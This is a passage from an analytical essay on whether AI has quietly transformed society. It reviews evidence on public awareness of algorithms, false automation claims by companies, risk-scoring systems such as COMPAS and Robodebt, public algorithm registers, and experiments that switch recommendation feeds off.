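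Recognition also requires knowing what the AI can do, and this part is probably weaker. Gottfried and colleagues found that 51% of adults never use a chatbot, and most of them do not expect to start within a year. These adults may know that ChatGPT is AI, but they have no direct experience of what it can do. They are better support for the claim that transformative AI has gone unnoticed than people who check the weather.

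### Systems that people do not know exist

All these polls depend on how people understand the term AI. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, tested the more basic question of whether Facebook users knew that an algorithm chose which of their friends' posts they saw. The researchers asked 40 people whether a story would appear in their feed if a friend shared it with all her friends. They also asked whether people had missed stories, and why. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook filtered the feed.

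All but one of the participants used Facebook at least once a day, so frequent use wasn't enough to reveal the filter. People who didn't know about it thought they missed stories because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. Some concluded that friends were deliberately leaving them out. Most of the 15 who did know had worked it out for themselves, and 12 of them had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others.

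The researchers then showed participants every story their friends had posted beside the stories Facebook had displayed. Many of those who had not known that Facebook filtered stories were surprised and angry. Two to six months later, most were about as satisfied with Facebook as before, but they used it more actively.

The 62.5% is a rough estimate. The participants came from the Champaign, Illinois, area, and 21 of them studied or worked at the University of Illinois. The researchers set quotas for age, gender, race and socioeconomic status, but did not draw a random sample. Even a random sample of 40 would have a margin of error of about 15 points. Social Science Space, which dates the interviews to 2013, describes the 62.5% as unaware "or uncertain", a looser category than the paper's. The figure also predates years of public argument about social media algorithms, so it isn't good evidence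 of what users know today.

A larger Pew survey, reposted in beSpacific's *Many Facebook users don't understand how the site's news feed works*, asked American users whether they understood why their feed included some posts and not others. Notable shares did not clearly understand how it worked. This is a harder test than Sarah's story, because people can know that a feed leaves posts out without knowing why. They can also know that their feed is filtered without knowing that the filter uses machine learning.

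Facebook's users could compare one friend with another, but a person turned down by an official scoring system usually sees only their own result. They may have to rely on a public register of algorithms to learn that the system exists, and a poll about products will miss them.

### The AI effect

People may also know what a program does and still not call it AI. The "AI effect" is the habit of no longer regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" in her 2004 book *Machines Who Think*. Other fields absorb the programs that work, which leaves AI researchers with the problems they have not solved. The robotics researcher Rodney Brooks said in 2002 that once people understand a system, they tend to regard it as "just computation".

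Reading printed text and recognising speech were once central problems in AI, and many people now think of them as ordinary software. People may see spam filters the same way, which could explain why the spam filter had the lowest score in Pew's quiz. A simpler explanation is that spam filters work in the background, and people rarely have a reason to think about one that works well.

People are sometimes right to reclassify a task once a machine can do it, though this AI effect can seem unfair to machines. Chess was long a standard example of human intelligence, and it was natural to expect that a machine able to beat the world champion would be good at other things too. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, largely by searching through enormous numbers of positions, but it couldn't hold a conversation or plan a holiday. This showed that a machine could excel at chess without general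 intelligence, which was a good reason to stop treating chess as a test of it.

Brooks's "just computation" is harder to defend as a reason for withholding the label. Everything a computer does is computation, so applying this rule consistently would deny the label even to software that could do every job in the economy. It makes more sense to ask whether success at one task predicts success at others, which Deep Blue's success at chess did not. A language model that can translate, summarise contracts and write programs is harder to dismiss on these grounds because it has some of the breadth that Deep Blue lacked.

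The AI effect can explain why people overlook the AI in a spam filter, but it is no reason to think the overlooked AI is powerful.

### When people did the work

The opposite mistake is to credit AI with work it didn't do. Companies have a motive to encourage this mistake, because the term "AI" attracts customers and investors. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024) announced settlements with two investment advisers it had accused of making false claims about their use of AI. Delphia had said it used clients' data to make its AI better at predicting which companies were about to succeed, but according to the SEC it did not have the AI it described. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

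A case against Presto Automation, which sold a system for taking spoken orders at fast-food drive-throughs, shows how a product can mislead. Presto told investors that the system eliminated human order taking. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the first version of the company's own technology, in use from September 2022, transcribed the customer's speech for workers in places such as the Philippines and India, who entered every order by hand. The system then converted a confirmation to speech and played it to the customer. In a more advanced version that Presto began testing in June 2023, workers still entered about 70% of orders.

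Presto had nevertheless reported a "non-intervention" rate above 95%. It counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so an order typed in by a worker overseas could count as needing no intervention. In January 2023 an executive objected internally that investors were not hearing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". This was a slight exaggeration, because the product did use AI to recognize speech. A customer who told Gallup that they had used AI at the drive-through would have been right, but could easily have misunderstood what it did. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, and *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product* (Perera, 2025) describes the settlement as non-monetary.

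Nate, a shopping app, promised to complete a purchase on any retail website with one tap. In April 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York accused Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, of raising more than $40 million by falsely claiming that AI did this without human help (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). Prosecutors say that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand and that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent". They also say that in late 2021 Saniger had engineers build simple bots, after telling investors that Nate did not use them.

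Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud for 'AI'* quotes earlier press reporting that between 60% and 100% of transactions in 2021 were manual. At the low end of that range, a good deal could have been automated, though not necessarily by AI. No court has decided the matter. *The First Real Test*, a 2026 review of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that Saniger pleaded not guilty and has a status conference on November 5, 2026. It calls his case the first of its kind to head for trial instead of a settlement.

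In a newer case, prosecutors unsealed charges in April 2026 against the chief executive and chief financial officer of iLearningEngines, a corporate training company that claimed to use AI, as Walter (2026) reports in *How A Founder's AI Pitch Deck Can Become A Crime Scene*. According to Quinn Emanuel, the alleged false statements concerned the company's finances, so the case does not show that people were secretly doing the AI's work.

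We cannot infer from these cases how common the practice is, because regulators pursue only a few companies, mostly over what those companies told investors. The cases also don't show what AI can do now. Presto's early system needed a person for every order, but a system built in 2026 might not. They do suggest a practical way to check any claim of automation, which is to count every human action needed to finish the task, wherever the person sits. The same check applies to driverless cars that call on remote staff.

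## Decision systems in welfare, justice, credit and health

A decision system is software that scores or sorts people to decide, or help decide, how an institution treats them. Welfare offices use such systems to look for overpayments, courts to estimate who will reoffend, lenders to set credit limits, and hospitals to choose patients for extra care. Their consequences can be serious, and polls about everyday products miss them. This makes them look like a strong example of AI that already shapes lives unnoticed, though it doesn't show whether the software is intelligent.

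### From records to an action

An institution chooses something to predict, such as a new arrest within two years, and collects records of people whose outcome it already knows. A developer fits a formula to these records. For each new case, staff enter the person's records and the formula produces a score. The action taken depends on whether the score crosses a threshold.

American courts use COMPAS, a commercial product, to estimate the risk of reoffending. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, staff ask defendants 137 questions after arrest, including whether their parents have ever been to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. The software then returns a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high.

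The threshold for labelling someone high-risk matters as much as the formula that produces the score. COMPAS scores are deciles, so each should cover about a tenth of the group the developer used to calibrate them. If the high-risk band began at 7 instead of 8, it would include about 40% of that group instead of 30%, but the software's predictions would be no more accurate.

Any AI in these decision systems is in the formula that turns a person's records into a prediction. To measure how much it contributes, researchers can give an advanced model and a simple rule the same records, then compare how accurate their predictions are for people whose data was not used to develop either one. This is a removal test in which the simple rule is the best substitute for the advanced model. If the advanced model is only slightly more accurate, the institution could do nearly everything it does now without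 advanced AI. The result depends on the choice of rule, since almost any model can predict better than a bad rule.

### COMPAS against two facts

Dressel and Farid (2018) ran this comparison on COMPAS in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*. By then courts had used COMPAS on more than a million offenders, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

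IEEE Spectrum's *Court software no better than Mechanical Turk at predicting repeat crime* describes a study that began with 400 untrained online workers. Each worker read 50 short descriptions from a pool of 1,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each defendant would be rearrested within two years. The descriptions gave seven facts, including sex, age and criminal history, but not race. The workers were right 62% of the time on average, and the court software, COMPAS, was right 65% of the time. In these data 48% of defendants were rearrested within two years, so predicting that nobody would be rearrested would have been right 52% of the time.

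Dressel and Farid then fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula for yes-or-no outcomes, to the same seven facts. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* (2019) gives the regression's accuracy as 66.6%, against 65.4% for COMPAS. A regression that used only age and the number of previous convictions did almost exactly as well as COMPAS. They also tried a more flexible, non-linear model on all seven facts, and it did no better than the first regression.

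The company that sells COMPAS, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk score has only six inputs and that most of the 137 questions concern a defendant's needs. The correction is fair, but it makes COMPAS look even more like a simple rule. The company also suspected that Dressel and Farid had tested their two-fact formula on the data they used to build it. But they trained it on 80% of the cases and tested it on the rest, over many random splits, though all the cases came from one county.

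The company's best point was that COMPAS can be useful even if a simple rule performs equally well. It noted that COMPAS scored about 0.70 on a common measure of ranking, which means it gives a randomly chosen reoffender a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender about 70% of the time. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues similarly replied that the algorithm had outperformed individual people and matched a group of 20.

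People may also have done unusually well in this experiment. Dressel and Farid told the workers after every case whether they had been right, feedback that judges rarely get. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with 645 participants and four datasets, and gave only some participants this feedback. On the original data they got nearly the same result: people with feedback were right in 64% of cases, COMPAS in 65% and their own logistic regression in 68%.

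On the other three sets, people did consistently worse than the algorithms. In one set, only 11% of defendants were rearrested for a violent crime. COMPAS and the regression were each right 89% of the time, people with feedback 83% and people without it 60%. Predicting that nobody would be rearrested would also have been right 89% of the time, so rankings are more informative. In a southwestern state, the half of offenders whom people rated riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison. A checklist older than COMPAS put 74% of them in its riskiest half, and the regression 80%.

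This is good evidence for using a formula instead of unaided judgement, but not for using advanced AI, because the formula that did better was a logistic regression. A court that removed COMPAS might well make worse predictions if judges had to rely on their own judgement, but probably not if it used a short formula instead.

An accuracy figure also doesn't show whom the errors affect. The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores for more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County. According to *Algorithmic fairness*, Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their White counterparts to have a higher-risk score. Dressel and Farid found the same problem in their own simple formula.

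### Predicting lives years ahead

COMPAS is one product from the 1990s, so its result might be weak evidence of the best that machine learning can do. The Fragile Families Challenge tested a much wider range of methods. The organisers had data on American children born in large cities between 1998 and 2000, with surveys at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9. They asked researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and a parent's layoff, and withheld some of the answers to score the predictions. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that 160 teams took part.

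*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports how well entrants predicted six life outcomes. The organisers scored entries by R², where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than predicting the average for everyone. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They only modestly beat the organisers' benchmark, a regression with four variables chosen by an expert.

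Six outcomes are a small sample, and the organisers might have picked unusually hard ones. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, therefore used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes, from honours courses to household income. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, chose the best on one part of the data and scored it on another. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average for everyone.

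They compared each winner with a regression on the single most useful fact. The median gain was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median gain was only 0.06. One of the largest gains was for height at 15, where the complex model scored 0.62 and the simple one, which used only the child's sex, scored 0.33. Adding the child's height percentile at age 9 raised the simple model's score to 0.62 as well.

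These results have limits. Cantrell and colleagues had data on 2,121 families, which is few for machine learning, and used standard methods instead of the newest ones. The predictions were also for six years ahead, while a welfare office may only want to know what will happen next month.

Some of these excuses do not apply to a Dutch competition in which 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026, *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register*). Some teams used a survey of about 1,400 people. Others used government records on the whole population, with about 4 million people for training. Two of those teams used the kinds of model the 2021 forum poster had in mind: a transformer trained on life histories and a large language model that processed each history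 as text.

The main measure was F1, which combines the share of births that a model finds with the share of its predicted births that are right. With the government records, the transformer and the language model both scored 0.57. The winner scored 0.59 with an ensemble of decision trees, an established method that adds up the results of many small sets of yes-or-no questions. The ensemble found 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it picked had one.

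How much the trees gained depends on which simple rule they are compared with. On the government records, a regression on basic facts such as age, partnership and existing children scored 0.19, and the trees tripled that score. In the survey, however, researchers could also use people's stated plans to have children. A regression on that one answer scored 0.64, while the best model scored 0.76, and only 38% of entries beat the regression.

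More data would probably not help much. The winning model on government records improved very little after about 100,000 training cases, and all five of the best models missed the same 21% of people who had a child. Sivak and colleagues also simulated the role of chance in conception and pregnancy, and estimated that even a perfect model of everything else would score between 0.88 and 0.96 on those records. Chance in reproduction therefore explains only part of why the models fall short of a perfect score. The rest may come from unrecorded facts, weaknesses in the methods or other kinds of chance.

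In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families from the American survey at length to look for causes of the prediction errors. Some of the error came from events that happened after the survey interviewers visited, and some from circumstances that the survey questions missed. Better software cannot recover either from the same records.

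*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that predictions from the data typically available are very likely to be poor, particularly for young and marginalised people, and that simple models often compete with complex ones. This seems to me the right summary of the evidence, which doesn't show that lives are unpredictable in principle. It is also the relevant conclusion for welfare and justice, where officials have to work with the records they hold.

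Language models could make new kinds of records usable for prediction. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than* reports that predictions based on childhood essays by people born in Britain in 1958 were nearly as accurate as, or more accurate than, those based on genetic data or expert assessment. A short formula cannot process an essay, so the advanced model adds something here. But the sample covers one generation in one country, and predicting ability from a piece of writing is quite different from predicting an eviction.

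### Credit and fraud

Lenders have better conditions for machine learning than welfare offices do. A bank has millions of accounts, sees what customers do every day and learns within months who has stopped paying.

Khandani, Kim and Lo (2010), in *Consumer credit-risk models via machine-learning algorithms*, combined the transactions of a major bank's customers with credit bureau data from 2005 to 2009. They estimated that the bank could save 6% to 25% of its total losses by cutting credit lines based on the model's forecasts. The range is wide because the saving depends on how much the bank would lose by cutting off good customers. The estimate compares using the model with using no such forecasts, so a simpler score might have achieved some of the saving.

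*Predicting Consumer Default* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2019) came closer to comparing methods on the same data. Its deep learning model drew on the same data as standard credit scores and consistently outperformed them. This result favors machine learning, and it has no close equivalent in the studies of reoffending or family life.

Criminals who commit card fraud also change their methods, so a model that retrains on recent payments should do better than rules written last year. But a useful gain may not change much for the public. If a lender loses $1 billion a year, cutting losses by 6% would save $60 million, easily enough to pay for the model. Most borrowers would still get roughly the same decision under the older score.

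### Robodebt and the health algorithm

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a useful control case because it had very large effects without using AI. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared the income welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. When it lacked fortnightly figures, it divided the annual income by 26 and assumed the person had earned the same amount every fortnight.

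Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job and truthfully reports no income while she claims benefits in the second half. The program averages her earnings over the whole year, which comes to A$1,000 a fortnight. It treats that amount as undeclared income for each fortnight she claimed benefits and calculates a debt. She then has to find old payslips to prove that she doesn't owe it.

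An Australian government scheme relied on automated income averaging, which a pocket calculator could do. Yet in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court wrote that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* notes that a Royal Commission later found that the scheme's reliance on automated averaging did not comply with the Social Security Act.

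*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a more sophisticated product, an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. It used insurance claims to predict what each patient would cost in the coming year, and patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. By industry estimates, tools of this type covered about 200 million Americans a year.

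The researchers compared the scores of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at one large hospital with their health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so their predicted costs were lower. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

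Even a model that forecast costs perfectly would have ranked sick Black patients too low, because the developer had chosen costs as a stand-in for need. When the researchers worked with the developer to predict a mixture of health and cost instead, the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients at the same score fell by 84%.

In both cases the institution's power determined the size of the effect. The Australian government could demand money from hundreds of thousands of people and make them prove they didn't owe it, and the hospitals could give or withhold care. We therefore need to measure institutional power separately from technical capability. Robodebt had a great deal of power and almost no capability, while a research model that reads children's essays may have considerable capability and no power. Power depends on how many people the system scores, what they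 stand to lose, whether staff must approve each action, and how hard it is to appeal. We can measure capability by how much the system improves on the best simple rule.

### Finding out what is in use

Someone outside the institution can rarely run any of these tests, but several governments now publish registers of the systems they use.

In Britain, public bodies describe their tools in the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template with a public repository. The government introduced it in 2021 and later made it mandatory for central government. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them less than a year old. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website, later counted 125. It says that by the end of 2025 departments had published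 a record for every tool they had identified by March 2025 and considered in scope, but this excludes the public bodies attached to those departments. Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, a private collection, has the highest count, with 136 records from 73 bodies.

The Dutch register is much larger. Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 513 participating organisations and 1,450 algorithm descriptions on June 5, 2026, up from 1,034 descriptions the previous July. Amsterdam had published 69 and Utrecht 45, while some cities, such as Deventer, had joined without publishing any.

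Not all of the 1,450 entries in the Algorithm Register are AI systems. One describes how the Dutch health inspectorate decides which new care providers to look at first, using a decision tree that staff built from written rules. This breadth is useful for studying institutional power, because a register limited to AI could have left out Robodebt.

GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that the US federal inventory, which covers AI specifically, listed 3,611 uses at 56 agencies in 2025, up 105% from 1,757 a year earlier. Only 1,818 of them were in use or in pilots, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government more than* (2026). Many of the listed uses, such as chatbots and tools that summarise documents, play no part in deciding how to treat people.

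Even the growth rate is in doubt. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* puts it at 69%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,140. When FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the report, whether agencies were using more AI or just reporting it better, she said, "It's probably both and also NASA." NASA's list had grown by about 2,260%, to 425 uses.

The European Union's database should eventually cover private companies too. The EU's AI Act treats certain uses as high-risk, including software that assesses creditworthiness. Amendments now in force have delayed the high-risk rules, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 for systems inside other products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).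 Until then, outsiders cannot expect a complete list.

The developer of a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses may decide that its own product is not high-risk. The European Commission had proposed that such developers should no longer have to register, but *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Parliament and the Council restored the duty. Without it, companies with something to hide could exempt their products without the public knowing. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that these developers will have to supply less information than before. Police, migration and border systems will go into a part of the database that the public cannot see.

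All these registers are incomplete, and nobody knows exactly by how much. In December 2024, Open State Foundation's *Maatschappelijke partners presenteren 5 sterren-model* estimated that Dutch public bodies had published only 2% of their impactful algorithms after two years. The estimate comes from campaigners and the register has grown a lot since, but official figures also show gaps. A government report in Officiële bekendmakingen says the Dutch tax authority had identified 84 impactful algorithms and published 35 descriptions, some of which cover several algorithms at once, while the customs service had published all 48 of its own.

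Some of the gaps in the American lists are deliberate. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) did not require agencies to list ordinary commercial products individually, and it exempted the Defense Department from the December 2025 reporting of those products. Brookings adds that agencies report on themselves, that some offices are unsure what to include, and that the lists omit AI deployed by the Department of Government Efficiency.

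In October 2025, the office of Australia's information commissioner searched the websites of 23 agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions, to check whether they were doing so. Mondaq's *Automated decision‑making and public reporting* reports that 17% disclosed that they automated decisions, 39% mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and 43% did not mention it. Some of the agencies that did not mention it may never have used their authority. But the office found outside evidence that two more agencies were automating decisions, including one that calculated fees that way.

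A register entry can therefore show that a system exists, but a missing entry is only weak evidence that no system exists. An agency's contracts, the laws that authorise automation, court cases and replies to freedom of information requests can also help show how it makes decisions. A private lender or insurer may leave almost no such public records.

### Irreversible change in one domain

Decision systems might still reach the lowest of the three levels of transformation if they have changed a single domain, such as criminal justice or welfare, in a practically irreversible way.

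The best argument that they do is that institutions adapt to them. Lin and colleagues note that risk assessment was central to a federal prison reform law in the United States and to many local efforts to jail fewer people. Once a law requires a score, agencies hire fewer people to read files, and caseloads grow to match. Judges also have a reason to follow the score, because they can use it to defend their decisions and will be blamed if they release someone with a high score who then commits a crime. After twenty years, few officials may have the knowledge or the will to work without scores, even if the formula has only two variables.

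I think this argument might show that scoring people is hard to reverse, but it doesn't show that AI made it so. Courts could replace COMPAS with a regression on age and previous convictions and lose very little, so they don't depend on the more complex product. Any lasting change in these institutions came mainly from keeping digital records and trusting numbers, so it shouldn't count under a definition based on what AI has done.

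Robodebt would not qualify either, despite the distress it caused, because Australia was able to stop the averaging, cancel debts and return money.

Credit and fraud detection are better candidates, because machine learning has a measured advantage there over the older scores and rules. They would qualify if banks could no longer run cards and online payments at a tolerable cost without it. The savings that Khandani, Kim and Lo estimated are too small to suggest this for credit. It is more plausible for fraud, because criminals would quickly exploit a return to fixed rules, but outsiders could not be confident unless a bank published the results of switching its models off.

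## Recommendation algorithms and what happens when they are switched off

Outsiders can learn more about recommendation algorithms, which choose and order the items a user sees, than about banks' fraud models. Companies often freeze or replace these algorithms for some users, and researchers have published several of the results. Recommendation algorithms are also a better candidate for overlooked AI than the scoring systems of courts and welfare offices, because billions of people use them and some now run on transformers, the design the 2021 forum poster had in mind.

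### How a feed is built

X, formerly Twitter, released the code for its "For You" feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The system first gathers candidate posts, since it cannot consider every post on the platform in detail. According to xAI's documentation, *X algorithm*, some candidates come from accounts the user follows, and a search of the whole platform finds others from accounts the user doesn't follow. Later updates added more sources, including modules for ads and suggested accounts to follow.

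A transformer adapted from the language model Grok then predicts how likely this user is to like each candidate, reply to it, repost it and so on. The system combines the predictions into one score, filters out some posts, and sorts the rest so that the highest score comes first. The score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the company gives that action. The model learns to predict these probabilities from past behaviour, but people at the company decide what the weights should reward. A weight can be negative, so a post falls in the ranking if the user is likely to report it.

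In 2023, Twitter disclosed the weights its recommendation algorithm used. A like counted half as much as a retweet, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author then answered counted as much as 75, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The predicted chance of negative feedback, such as clicking "not interested in this tweet", also had a high weight. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* calls this welcome because users could improve their feeds by taking a little time to mark what they didn't want.

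Suppose a feed has three candidate posts for one user: a friend's holiday photo, a news report and a political insult. The probabilities below are invented. A like has a weight of 0.5 and a repost a weight of 1, as in 2023. The last two columns differ only in the weight on replies.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a repost | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 27 | Score if a reply counts 1 |
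|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 1% | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| News report | 10% | 4% | 2% | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Political insult | 4% | 2% | 5% | 1.39 | 0.09 |

With the 2023 reply weight of 27, the insult scores 0.5 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.02 + 27 × 0.05 = 1.39 and comes first. If a reply counts the same as a repost, the order reverses and the photo comes first. Any reply weight above 2 in this example puts the insult at the top and the photo at the bottom.

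The predictions are the same in both cases, so a company can change what millions of people see without changing what its AI can do. An experiment that compares a feed with and without its algorithm measures the combined effect of the quality of the predictions and the choice of weights.

### Choosing the substitute

The forum participant who imagined taking away every product that relies on machine learning did not say what would replace each one. A feed's algorithm would need a replacement, because posts must appear in some order. The algorithm's effect is therefore the difference between the outcome with it and the outcome with the best substitute. Comparing it with no feed at all would wrongly attribute everything people do on the platform to the algorithm.

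Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) write in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* that recommendations drive about 80% of the 97 billion hours people watched on Netflix in the first half of 2026, or about 78 billion hours. The 80% seems to come from a 2015 paper. That share counts all viewing that started from a recommendation, though many people would have found the same programme, or another they liked nearly as much, without one.

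*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much viewing would disappear if Netflix used a simpler way of choosing recommendations. The researchers modelled the viewing choices of about 2 million American subscribers over 35 days in early 2025, from a catalogue of about 7,000 titles. Their model separates how much a viewer would want a title anyway from the extra chance of watching it because it is recommended, which let them simulate the change. They defined engagement as the chance that a subscriber watches anything on a given day.

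| Substitute for the current algorithm | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, the standard method of about 2015 | −4% | +37.5% |
| The same list of popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Titles picked at random | −16% | −2.5% |

Matrix factorisation learns a short list of numbers for each viewer and each title from past viewing, then multiplies the two lists to predict how well the title suits the viewer. Because this is also machine learning, the right comparison for the current system depends on the claim. Someone who says that machine learning as a whole has transformed television should compare it with the popularity list, which leads to 12% fewer viewing days. Someone who credits the advances of the past decade should compare it with matrix factorisation, which leads to 4% fewer. A subscriber who now watches something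 on 25 days out of 50 would watch on 22 days with the popularity list and 24 with matrix factorisation.

Even 4% is worth a lot to Netflix. In 2015, the company estimated that replacing matrix factorisation with a popularity list would cost it more than $1 billion. Its internal estimates imply that going back to matrix factorisation now would cost about as much.

These figures come from simulating a switch of 2 million people to a popularity list. Zielnicki and colleagues checked the model against a five-week experiment in which Netflix made some kinds of title more prominent and others less prominent for groups of about a million users each. The model's predictions of what people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with what they actually switched to. This is good evidence that the model can predict the effects of modest changes to the recommendations, but weaker evidence that it can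 predict the effects of replacing the whole system.

The 4% estimate could be too high or too low. The researchers did not tune their version of matrix factorisation, so a well-made older system might lose less. But the simulations leave out the possibility that viewers would stop trusting recommendations that got worse, which could make the loss larger. Netflix employed or paid all the authors.

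A real experiment on Netflix found a smaller effect because it only withheld updates to the algorithm. For 60 days from February 2025, the company kept some subscribers on a frozen version while the others received every update. Aridor and colleagues compared 8.5 million people in the two groups and found that the updates raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of days on which people watched something by 0.21%. For someone who watches ten hours a week, the updates added about two minutes a week.

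The table's last column measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which sums the squares of each title's share of viewing and rises when people watch fewer different things. Replacing the current algorithm with a popularity list would cut engagement by 12% but raise concentration by more than 40%. The switch might therefore change what people have in common with their neighbours much more than how long they watch television, and a removal test that counts only hours would miss that change.

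### Turning the feed off and on

On social media, the obvious substitute for an algorithmic feed is a chronological one, which shows the latest posts from the accounts a user follows. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to test the political effects of this substitute. They randomly gave chronological feeds to some of the users who had consented to take part, from September 24 to December 23, 2020, a period that included the American presidential election.

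People with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less content containing uncivil language. But the researchers found no detectable change in their political attitudes or in polarisation. The same collaboration also tested two other changes, showing people fewer reshared posts and showing them less from sources that shared their politics. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Guess, neither change affected political attitudes. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, took the results as evidence that there are limits to how much changing news feeds can depolarise people.

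Meta changed Facebook's algorithm while the experiment was running. After the election, it made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed to limit claims of voter fraud, and Guess and colleagues did not report them. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these changes altered the comparison group's feed. Using a different set of Facebook data, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around that time. *Science* published their criticism in September 2024 (Jackson, 2024, *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*). An accompanying editorial accepted that the emergency measures may have affected Guess and colleagues' conclusions, according to a news report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

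Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological share was 100, the algorithmic share was about 59. Undoing a 24% fall would raise it to about 78, so by this rough calculation the algorithmic share would be 22% lower instead of 41%. The true correction may well be smaller, because the experiment began six weeks before the election and the changes came after it. The two teams also measured untrustworthy content differently.

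The criticism means that, for much of its run, the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually restrained algorithm. So the result of a removal test depends on which version of the algorithm researchers remove, as well as on what they replace it with. The criticism doesn't prove that the ordinary algorithm changes people's politics.

A later experiment on X suggests another reason why switching off the algorithm had no visible effect on attitudes. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, without the company's help. The study was completed by 4,965 people. Before it began, 76% used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of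 switching the algorithm on as well as off.

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to hold a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. An index of all the questions about policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions.

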